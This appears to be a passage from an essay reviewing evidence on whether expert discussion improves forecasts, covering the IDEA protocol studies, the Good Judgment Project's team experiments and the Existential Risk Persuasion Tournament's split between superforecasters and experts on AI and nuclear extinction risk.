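Experts using IDEA state how sure they are of their own ranges, so an analyst has to rescale the ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 40, her range is 30 to 60, and she is 60% sure it contains the true value. To turn this into an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about 27 to 67. The expert sees the new range before the second round and can change it if it doesn't match what she believes.

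In the Great Barrier Reef study, Hemming and colleagues took 76 people, mostly researchers and managers with some connection to marine science, through these steps by email. Participants had two weeks to make their first estimates of 14 future conditions on the reef. Hemming's team divided them at random into eight groups, sent each group a chart of its members' anonymous estimates, and circulated comments for ten days. Fifty-eight people stayed for the second round. The team could score only 13 of the 14 questions because the agency that counts stranded turtles changed its method partway through.

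For one question, participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, a survey would find per two-minute tow on one reef. The answer was 0.14. One participant had written 60, apparently thinking of the percentage of coral cover, and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. Another had misplaced the reef on the map and lowered their guess to 4. Both estimates improved greatly because participants corrected slips, without anyone having to win an argument.

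A second test comes from Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*. The Australian Department of Defence wanted to know how many of a new type of aircraft it would lose over the years. Nobody can score those estimates yet, so the researchers also asked 14 related questions whose answers they could check, almost all about past events. The experts answered by email and then met in two-day workshops. Eleven of the 20 who finished had seen the answer to at least one question, some because they misread the instructions and followed links that were off limits. The researchers excluded these eleven, so the results cover only nine people, all men.

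In the table, the change from the first column of figures to the second is the gain from averaging, and the change from the second to the third is the gain from the second estimate. Errors run from 0 to a maximum of 0.31. They depend on how widely the answers to a question varied, so they can't be compared between the two studies.

| | Typical person, first estimate | Average of first estimates | Average of second estimates |
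|---|---|---|---|
| Reef: error of best guess | 0.042 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Reef: 80% ranges that held the truth | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Aircraft: error of best guess | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Aircraft: 90% ranges that held the truth | 36% | 93% | 93% |

In the reef study, averaging cut the error of the best guesses by about a quarter, and the second estimate cut the remaining error by about an eighth. The aircraft figures are coarser but follow much the same pattern. In each study, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the total improvement came from averaging, which required only the first questionnaire.

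Individuals gained more from the second round than the averages did. On the reef questions, the typical person's error fell from 0.042 to 0.035, which was still worse than the average of the first estimates. In the aircraft study, the typical expert's second guess was about as accurate as the average. This fits the math of averaging, which removes less error when people's estimates are closer together. Participants in the reef study changed their best guesses on a median of 3 of the 13 questions. About two-thirds of a typical person's changes improved accuracy, but only about half of the resulting changes to a group's average did.

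### Experts' ranges are too narrow

The bottom row of the table shows how overconfident experts can be. Ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so about five times in 14. According to Hemming and colleagues, this is close to earlier findings in other engineering work. Neither years of experience nor experts' ratings of their own knowledge predicted who did better. The reef participants were less overconfident. The men's 80% ranges contained the true value 61% of the time and the women's 81%, partly because the women gave wider ranges.

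Averaging removed the overconfidence in the aircraft study but did not reduce it in the reef study, probably because the researchers averaged in different ways. Suppose three experts give 90% ranges of 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34. In the aircraft study, the researchers averaged the experts' whole probability distributions, which would give a combined range of roughly 10 to 34. In the reef study, they averaged the ends of the ranges, which would give 20 to 24, as narrow as any one expert's range. Only the first method widens the combined range when experts disagree, but it also makes the forecast less precise. The combined ranges in the aircraft study were about twice as wide as the typical expert's.

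Discussion also helped individual experts here. After the workshops, eight of the nine aircraft experts gave ranges that contained the true value more often, typically on two or three more of the 14 questions, but six of the nine still failed a statistical test of calibration.

An organizer can also improve the average by giving some experts more weight than others. Roger Cooke's "classical model", another of the five protocols on ISPOR's list, weights experts by their performance on test questions with known answers. In the aircraft study, this narrowed the combined ranges, which still contained the true value 93% of the time, but the advantage over equal weights shrank after the discussion. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues cite a review of 73 past expert panels in which performance weights beat equal weights on 54. However, good test questions are hard to write, and the aircraft study lost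 more than half its experts because of its test questions.

### Forecasts of world events

IDEA's developers refined it as one of five university teams in the intelligence agency's geopolitical contest. Over four years, 150 people, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, answered questions in groups of about ten. One question asked whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013.

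Hanea and colleagues found that most participants had better average Brier scores after discussion than before it. People who commented more and shared or read more material also had better scores. The researchers take this as support for discussion, though careful people may simply both read more and forecast better. Participants also gave narrower ranges after discussion, largely regardless of how active they were. Hanea and colleagues suspect that seeing other people's ranges was enough to make participants more confident. The students in Zurich who saw each other's estimates also became more confident, without becoming more accurate as a group.

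The average matters more to an organizer than the individual scores, and discussion could have weakened it by making the members' errors more alike. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* reports that the loss of independence was relatively modest and that gains in group accuracy made up for it. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) compares the averaged second estimates with an equally weighted average of forecasts and with a prediction market. IDEA did well against both, but some of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers thought their study may have been too small to detect some important effects. The contest therefore gives good evidence that people improved between their first and second estimates, but weaker evidence that the final forecast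 beat a simple average.

### Forecasts of which findings will replicate

Experts can also be asked to predict whether published findings will replicate, meaning that a new study of the same claim gets a statistically significant result in the same direction. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims (55%) replicated, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right just over half the time.

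The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne uses IDEA to forecast whether research claims will replicate. Small groups assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months for a program funded by DARPA, a US defense research agency (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023, *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*). In workshops, a group took about half an hour per claim. Since nobody had yet tried to replicate most of these claims, the team checked the method on 25 older ones whose replication results were known.

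*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compares people's forecasts before and after group discussion. Twenty-five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, worked in five groups over two days in Rotterdam. They spent about 15 minutes reading each claim and privately estimating the probability that it would replicate, then another 15 minutes discussing it before giving a second estimate. Of the 625 second estimates, 254 were closer to the truth than the first, 121 were further away and 250 were the same. Estimates that improved did so by an average of 13 percentage points, and those that got worse did so by 11, for a net movement of about 3 points toward the right answer across all estimates. The typical Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved by 0.03, and 20 of the 25 people did better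 the second time.

The average of everyone's judgments was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the claims. That figure reflects both discussion and averaging, so we can't tell from it how much discussion added. Fraser and colleagues cite surveys, in which people answered separately without discussion, that were right on 86% of 21 claims from *Nature* and *Science*, and on 61% and 67% of the claims in other sets. The sets were not equally hard, so the scores don't show that any one method is better. The Rotterdam participants may also have known some of the answers, because the replication results were public. Facilitators asked anyone who was confident of knowing a result to stay out of that discussion, but someone who vaguely remembered a failed replication could still have used that memory.

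A later test avoided this problem by using claims that nobody had yet tried to replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) covers 100 claims from early pandemic papers posted before peer review. About 100 people experienced in assessing research and about 90 beginners used IDEA to forecast whether the claims would replicate. Independent teams then carried out 29 large replications, and 19 succeeded. After discussion, the experienced groups were on the right side of 50% for 61% of the tested claims and the beginners for 69%. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time.

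The researchers also measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the forecast and the result, so that a constant answer of 50% scores 0.50. After discussion, the experienced people scored 0.57 and the beginners 0.58, both slightly better than chance. Because this measure is not a proper scoring rule, someone who said 100% for every claim would have scored 0.66. The discussion hardly changed the overall level of the forecasts either: the experienced groups' forecasts implied that 64.7% of the claims would replicate before they talked and 64.8% after.

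People probably have more to discuss when they judge psychology claims that other laboratories have examined for years than when they judge new claims about a pandemic. In the Rotterdam groups, someone could point out that a result came from a small sample or from a line of research with a poor record. Such clues may be less useful for judging hurried papers in a new field. If so, the strong result from Rotterdam is a poor guide to how well discussion works on unfamiliar questions, which are often the ones organizations most want experts to answer.

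### How much comes from a second look

The Rotterdam study and the tests of IDEA on the reef, the aircraft and world events had no control group that gave two estimates without discussion in between. Hemming and colleagues, writing about the reef, and Hanea and colleagues, writing about the intelligence contest, acknowledge that people may have improved just because they estimated a second time.

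Other experiments suggest that people improve their answers little by reconsidering them without discussion. When the Buenos Aires audience reconsidered questions it had not discussed, its averages improved by less than 3%. The volunteers who searched the web alone before forecasting world events did not improve. But these were laypeople who had only a few minutes. An expert with two weeks to reread a question, notice a misplaced decimal point and look up last year's figures might gain considerably more without any discussion. The reef organizers also reworded two ambiguous questions for everyone between the rounds, and the events were closer by the second round. A second questionnaire alone could therefore have produced some of that study's gain.

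Much the same people developed the IDEA protocol and tested it. Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea, Victoria Hemming and Bonnie Wintle repeatedly appear as authors, and Hemming ran the reef discussions herself. They took precautions in Rotterdam, for example, where the facilitators did not know which claims had replicated and the researchers registered their main hypotheses before analyzing the data. They also reported results unfavorable to IDEA, such as the small gains to the reef groups' averages. Still, a test by an unconnected team would be more convincing. It would need to randomly assign experts to answer once, answer twice alone, or answer before and after a discussion, and then compare the three groups' averages on the same future events.

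## Did forecasting teams gain from arguing with each other?

The Good Judgment Project, which won the geopolitical contest, made a comparison that was missing from the tests of IDEA. For two years, its researchers randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in teams. They offered everyone the same questions, so both groups had the same time to read the news and reconsider their forecasts.

### Alone, with the crowd's numbers, or in a team

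The contest supplied 199 questions over the two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training. The project paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, and posted leaderboards of the best scores.

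In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to one of three arrangements. Some worked alone, others worked alone but could see the spread of everyone's probabilities, and the rest joined the discussion teams of up to 25 people. Team members also learned to demand good evidence, explain their forecasts and criticize one another's reasoning constructively. The aim was for the benefits of a team, such as varied knowledge and accountability, to outweigh drawbacks such as pressure to conform (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). The website did not systematically show team members their teammates' forecasts, so in that respect they had less information than the people who could see the crowd's probabilities.

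Some people in each arrangement also took a 45-minute course in probability. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates when they could, and to watch for overconfidence. Because the researchers assigned the course separately from the arrangements, they could compare teams with solo forecasters both with and without training.

In the second year, the researchers cut the teams to at most 15 people and dropped the arrangement in which people saw only the crowd's numbers. They also put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of their own.

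### What the teams scored

In the first year, teams were more accurate than people who saw only the numbers, and those people were more accurate than people who worked alone. Both gaps were far too large to be due to chance. Teams beat solo forecasters again in the second year. The table gives Mellers and colleagues' average Brier scores, which run from 0 (perfect) to 2, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

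| | Untrained, first week | Untrained, last week | Trained, first week | Trained, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, alone with the crowd's numbers | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Year 1, in teams | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, in teams | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

In the last week of a question, untrained people in teams scored 0.22 in the first year and 0.16 in the second, where lower is better. Untrained people working alone scored 0.31 and 0.26. On a yes-or-no question, giving the right answer a chance of about 61% scores 0.31, and giving it about 67% scores 0.22. In the first year, the teams started out almost level with the solo forecasters and pulled ahead as the deadline approached, perhaps because they had more news to share by then.

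Seeing the crowd's forecasts alone barely helped untrained people, who scored 0.30 in the last week with them and 0.31 without. This is surprising, because a forecaster who adopted the crowd's average would have scored at least as well as the crowd's typical member. Perhaps untrained people didn't know how to use the forecasts. Trained people, whose course had recommended averaging, improved from 0.29 to 0.23 when they could see the crowd's forecasts, and reached 0.19 in teams, so they got more than half of the team's advantage without any conversation. But these are raw averages for people who picked their own questions, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

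Teams didn't do better on every question. One asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at around 20%, about how often such events happened, and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. These scores correspond to giving the event about a 15% and a 19% chance. The teams may well have been right to think it unlikely, but a single event can't show whether they were.

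### What else the teams shared

Mellers and colleagues also found that team members who wrote more comments were more accurate, though the link was weak. The correlation between the number of comments and the Brier score, where lower scores are better, was −0.19 in the first year and −0.22 in the second, which accounts for only 4% or 5% of the differences in accuracy between people. Arguing may explain little of even this, since people who write many comments probably also read more news and check the questions more often.

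*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* analyzes what the teams wrote, using a statistical method that sorts texts by topic. More cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities. This is some evidence that the quality of the discussion mattered. But nobody assigned teams to be cooperative, and able people may find it easier to cooperate and to reason in probabilities.

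It is hard to credit argument for the teams' gains, mainly because the teams differed from the solo forecasters in several ways at once. Members sent each other news articles, encouraged one another, saw their team's score on a leaderboard and received extra instruction. If a teammate posts a report that a summit has been canceled, everyone's forecast of what the summit will achieve can improve without any argument. The experiment shows that the combination worked. To measure what argument contributed, researchers would need another set of teams that could share links and scores but not reasons.

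The superforecaster teams scored 0.07 in the last week of a question, equivalent to giving the right answer about an 81% chance. But the researchers had picked these people for their accuracy and had no equally good forecasters working alone that year to compare them with. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

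### Did the teams just choose better moments?

Forecasters in the contest could choose which questions to answer and when, so someone could look skillful by picking easy questions and waiting until the answers were nearly known. People in teams also answered fewer questions than people working alone. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalyzed the data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a person's ability from features of the test. After they controlled for such outside factors, the benefits of teams and training for forecasting ability shrank or disappeared, and in some cases reversed.

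Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts are skills that accurate forecasters need. This fairly describes the contest, but it is less convincing for an organizer who needs an answer to a particular question by a set date, and who therefore gains nothing from a forecaster's knowing when to wait.

The original analysis had already dealt with part of the problem by standardizing scores within each question, so choosing easy questions would not have helped much. The teams' advantage also remained after the researchers controlled for when each person first made a forecast and how many times they updated it. The two sides' statistical models therefore give different results on the same data. Mellers proposes to settle the matter with an adversarial collaboration in which everyone would answer every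 question during the same period.

### Bias, information and noise

If teams did improve forecasts, it would help to know what kind of error they removed. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model for this and illustrates it with a game in which people forecast the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. Without any other information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails, so her forecasts vary because she has information. Another forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and always says 36%, which is bias. A third mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one and also says 50% or 0%. His forecasts vary as much as the first forecaster's, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome, so it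 is noise.

Over many rounds, a forecaster who always says 25% gets an average Brier score of 0.375 on the scale from 0 to 2. The informed forecaster does better, at 0.25. The biased one scores about 0.40 and the noisy one 0.50.

To apply this to world events, the model assumes that each event depends on a hidden quantity, Z*, the sum of everything that bears on it. The event happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster forms an impression of that quantity, Z, from whatever she has noticed. Across many questions:

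- bias = average of Z − average of Z*
- information = Cov(Z, Z*)
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. The model sets the variance of Z* to 1, so information runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect foresight). The forecaster states a probability of Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. For a given Z, more information moves her forecast closer to 0 or 1. The model assumes that she is unaware of her own bias and noise, because otherwise she would correct for them.

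Satopää and colleagues fitted this model to forecasts made 30 days before the answers were known. They used only yes-or-no questions and arranged them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Bias here therefore means a tendency to expect too much or too little change. The Brier scores in the table below are on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes them half what they would be on the scale used above.

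| | Untrained, alone | Untrained, in teams | Trained, alone | Trained, in teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Information | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Noise | 1.07 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Brier score (0–1 scale) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Teams had less bias, more information and less noise, whether or not their members had taken the course. To estimate how much each change contributed, the researchers changed the three one at a time in all six possible orders and averaged the results, because the benefit of removing noise depends on how much bias and information remain. Less noise contributed the most in both groups. For untrained people, it accounted for about 59% of the teams' gain, with 26% from less bias and 14% from more information. For trained people, the shares were 45%, 34% and 21%.

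Satopää and colleagues suggest that people make fewer erratic forecasts when teammates can see them, because they lose status for confident mistakes. If so, much of the noise reduction came from accountability, and little came from the merits of anyone's arguments. They also acknowledge that the noise figure could include systematic errors the model doesn't represent, although they tested for this and thought it unlikely to matter much.

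The fall in bias is also less impressive than it may sound. Everyone except the superforecasters expected too much to happen. By the model's estimate, only 17% of events happened in the comparison of untrained people. Someone who had answered 17% to every question would have scored about 0.14, better than untrained people working alone (0.22) or in teams (0.18). In the comparison of trained people, where the share was 19%, the same approach would have scored about 0.15, which the trained teams only just beat. Nobody knew these percentages beforehand, but part of what teams gained was a better sense of how rarely things change, as may also have happened in the online experiment on world events.

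### The combined forecast

All of these scores are for individuals, and teams may improve the combined forecast less. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), the same researchers found that simple averaging works almost entirely by removing noise. An organizer who averages independent forecasts therefore gets much of the teams' largest benefit, noise reduction, without forming teams. The gains from less bias and more information should survive averaging. They made up about two-fifths of the total gain for untrained people and a little over half for trained people. This is only a rough guide, since teammates may share some of their noise.

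The project had a better method than a plain average. It used only recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the result away from 50%. The last step uses the formula

p̂ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the weighted average and a is a number chosen from earlier years' results. With a = 1.5, an average of 70% becomes 78%. This makes sense when people hold separate facts, like the three forecasters at 70% who could together justify 93%.

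*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers two seasons of the contest, in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction polls or prediction markets. In a poll, people state probabilities, either independently or in teams. In a market, they trade contracts that pay out only if an event happens, so a contract that pays $100 and trades at $30 implies a chance of about 30%. Traders can infer what others think from the price, but they don't hear one another's reasons, which makes markets a useful comparison with debate.

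The market price was more accurate than the simple average of the polls, but the team polls beat the market once the researchers applied their weights and adjustments, with the biggest advantage early in long questions. The study left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so their talent can't explain the result. To show that teams improve the combined forecast, the team polls would also have to beat independent polls combined with the same weights and adjustments. Even then, the gain could have come from the teams' shared news or motivation rather than their arguments.

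The teams' advantage over markets was smaller in the contest's fourth and last season. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the combined forecasts of 430 ordinary forecasters in teams with the prices set by 404 ordinary traders. On 136 questions, the teams' Brier score was 0.203 and the market's was 0.215, on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference could easily have been chance. This market used an automated dealer that always quoted a price, while traders in the earlier markets could trade only with each other. In a separate randomized test, Atanasov and colleagues found that markets with the automated dealer were more accurate, so the teams had earlier beaten a less accurate kind of market.

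The choice of forecasters mattered more than whether they worked in teams or traded in a market. Teams of superforecasters scored 0.156, and superforecasters who traded in a market scored 0.173. On average, using superforecasters instead of ordinary participants improved the score by 0.045, three times the 0.015 difference between teams and markets, even though there were only about a third as many superforecasters. A plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts beat the fully weighted and adjusted forecast of the ordinary teams by 15%. Superforecasters mostly chose or inherited their place in a team or market, so comparing their teams with their market gives weaker evidence than the same comparison among ordinary participants. Still, an organizer with a record of who has forecast well would probably gain more from using it than from organizing a discussion.

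### Short questions and volunteer forecasters

Half of the questions across the contest's four seasons closed within 82 days, which suited teams because members could share fresh news and soon learn how well they had done. The range of subjects suited teams poorly. The sponsor wanted to measure general forecasting skill with as little influence from specialized knowledge as possible, so it chose questions from many unrelated fields, from bond yields to Arctic sea ice. Specialists therefore had less to contribute than they might have on questions in their own field.

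Most of the volunteers were not domain experts, though they scored above the general population in intelligence and political knowledge. Some of the researchers, writing in Scientific American, called them large crowds of non-experts. Specialists forecasting events 30 years away would not have the scores and leaderboards that showed the volunteers, every few weeks, whose reasoning had proved sound.

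## What happened when skeptics and experts were paid to persuade each other?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and specialists questions such as whether a nuclear war will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Nobody will know the answers to such questions for decades. The institute offered participants money both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others.

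### Who argued, and about what

The tournament had 169 participants. The institute's full report lists 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run threats in general. That leaves 89 superforecasters, although the institute has also published the totals as 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement whose members write a lot about threats to humanity's survival.

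Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organizers merged the two kinds of team so that the two sides could debate. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise once more. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. They typically spent dozens of hours on the work, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

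Every participant had to estimate the chance that AI, nuclear weapons and other threats would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years, and extinction included a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The organizers spent about six months on definitions like these, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions on subjects such as AI progress, and could answer more. Clancy counts 59 questions, while the institute counts 172, probably because it treats each date as a separate question.

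### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. Prizes for accuracy about 2100 would not work, partly because of the long wait and partly because forecasters can spend the money only if humanity survives. Suppose a forecaster believes that humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct by 2100, and she is paid by her Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale. If humanity survives, a stated probability of q scores 2q², which is best when q is zero, so she should say 0% whatever she believes.

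The Brier score also barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecaster who says q scores worse than one who says p by an average of 2(p − q)². If the true chance of some disaster is 3%, a forecast of 0.38% scores only 0.0014 points worse on average than a forecast of 3%, a difference that would be too small to detect in any ordinary set of results.

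Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit such questions badly, because feedback comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. For questions about dates after 2030, the tournament instead used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and they scored better the closer these predictions came. Their own forecasts didn't affect their scores, so someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction would get a perfect score by correctly predicting that the experts will say 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%.

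A person who reads the evidence well should be able to predict the conclusions of others who are trying to find the right answer from the same evidence. If she can't predict what her opponents will say, she probably hasn't understood their arguments. People who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, although nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones.

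However, reciprocal scoring can't reward anyone for being right when everyone else is wrong. A reader of psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, gave the example of asking physicists in 1935 whether anyone would build an atomic bomb within ten years. A physicist who expected a bomb would have scored well only by predicting that her colleagues would dismiss the idea.

Reciprocal scoring also favors people who know each other. The superforecasters beat the experts at it, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may know how the others think.

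The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower chances of disaster from every source. Among the AI experts, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, while the fifth with the best reciprocal scores put it at 3%. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were, which lowers their reciprocal scores. They could make that mistake whether or not AI is dangerous, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean they are worse judges of AI risk.

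The pay for persuasion had a similar limitation. The institute planned bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted others' views accurately. Organizers can check whether an argument made readers' forecasts more accurate on a question that resolves in 2024, but on a question about 2100 they can see only whether it changed those forecasts.

### How far apart the two sides ended

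The table shows the two groups' median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament.

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | almost the same |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
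| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

The groups had started out roughly this far apart, and the institute found that few people changed their minds, including the most active participants.

The two groups' near-agreement on asteroids rules out the explanation that experts just handle tiny probabilities badly. If they did, they should have given high estimates for natural extinction too. Karger points out that people can estimate this risk from millions of years of evidence. No such record exists for AI and nuclear war, where the two groups disagreed.

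In the teams' written summaries on AI, the less worried participants doubted that progress would continue at its current speed, expected researchers to succeed in giving AI systems human values, and thought governments would keep dangerous systems out of use. They also stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One team noted that uncontacted tribes alone include about ten thousand people, twice the threshold for extinction. The more worried participants answered that computing power had grown exponentially for decades, that AI could help make engineered pathogens, and that people would hand control to AI systems because it would be efficient.

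The medians suggest that the uncontacted tribes played a fairly small part in the disagreement. Dividing the median chance of AI extinction by the median chance of AI catastrophe gives about a fifth for the superforecasters and a quarter for the experts. This is a rough calculation, because dividing two medians doesn't give the median of the individual ratios. But the two groups seem to have disagreed much more about whether an AI catastrophe would happen than about how often one would kill everyone.

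The dispute was also not mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a list of many abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labor cheaply and completely arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold.

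The two sides disagreed more about how such AI would affect the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks they disagreed about whether society would absorb the new abilities suddenly, or gradually and under regulation.

All these small percentages depend on how the organizers asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, the median chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of much rarer events. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, expected wording to affect the participants less, because the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but even a much smaller effect could be as large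 as the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

Since the sides did not converge, anyone who wants one number has to choose how to combine their forecasts. Clancy, who needed the risk of a biological disaster for an economic calculation, called the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" but still had to deal with the groups' disagreement. For extinction caused by AI, the mean of the two groups' medians is 1.7%, and the geometric mean is 1.1%. The median of all participants would depend on how many people the organizers happened to recruit from each group.

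### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger and colleagues found the result puzzling if participants were Bayesians, who revise their beliefs in proportion to the evidence. A Bayesian who meets dozens of thoughtful people with a very different forecast should usually move at least a little toward them. Karger and colleagues think the result is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when a score is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

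That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits honest disagreement. Suppose one person expects some measure of AI ability to grow by 20% a year and another expects 30%. After two years, the second forecast is only 17% higher than the first, but after 78 years it is about 500 times as high. Both people could be doing their best with the evidence, and their answers to a question about 2024 would be similar.

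A better test would compare how much people moved on questions that would be scored soon and on questions that would not. If fear of embarrassment makes people more honest, they should have changed their minds more readily on questions about 2024 than on questions about 2100. But Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament did not collect enough data to measure convergence on the short-range questions.

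Several participants gave another explanation, that hardly any debate took place. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that its quality was "barely above 'normal Internet person' level". He also denied being a superforecaster, though the organizers had apparently counted him as one. Another answered all the first-stage questions, lost interest when no discussion developed in his team, and asked to withdraw. He was tired of rewording the same general skepticism for some sixty questions. A biology expert could not persuade the superforecasters that new ways of engineering pathogens were dangerous, partly because the tournament's rules against sharing hazardous information kept him from giving details. On AI, he went along with what everyone else predicted.

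Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described practical obstacles. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then he had forgotten the subject. He would have preferred a team of three to five people over a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another said he had changed his mind in many good conversations but never in a comment thread.

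Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the persuasion stages, which lasted nearly three months, were of little use after the first couple of weeks. The organizers asked people to spread their attention over many questions, but he would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements about AI. His main success was with a man who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. He could check this argument for himself, as he could the explanation of a logic puzzle. McCluskey suspected that the man had other objections that never came up.

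In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Alexander made a similar case from the outside. He thought many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and he doubted that a few months of discussion, among many other topics, was enough to absorb them. One of his readers replied that the arguments contain no difficult mathematics, and that people may well have understood them and found them implausible. A participant on the skeptical side complained that most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning.

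People who comment on a blog may be the most dissatisfied participants, so these accounts can't show how typical the thin discussions were. The dropout figures are stronger evidence. Only 111 of the 169 participants completed all four stages. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. Experts who left early couldn't persuade anyone, and their first forecasts stayed unchanged. If the analysts kept those forecasts in the medians, the medians would look steadier than the opinions of the people who kept arguing.

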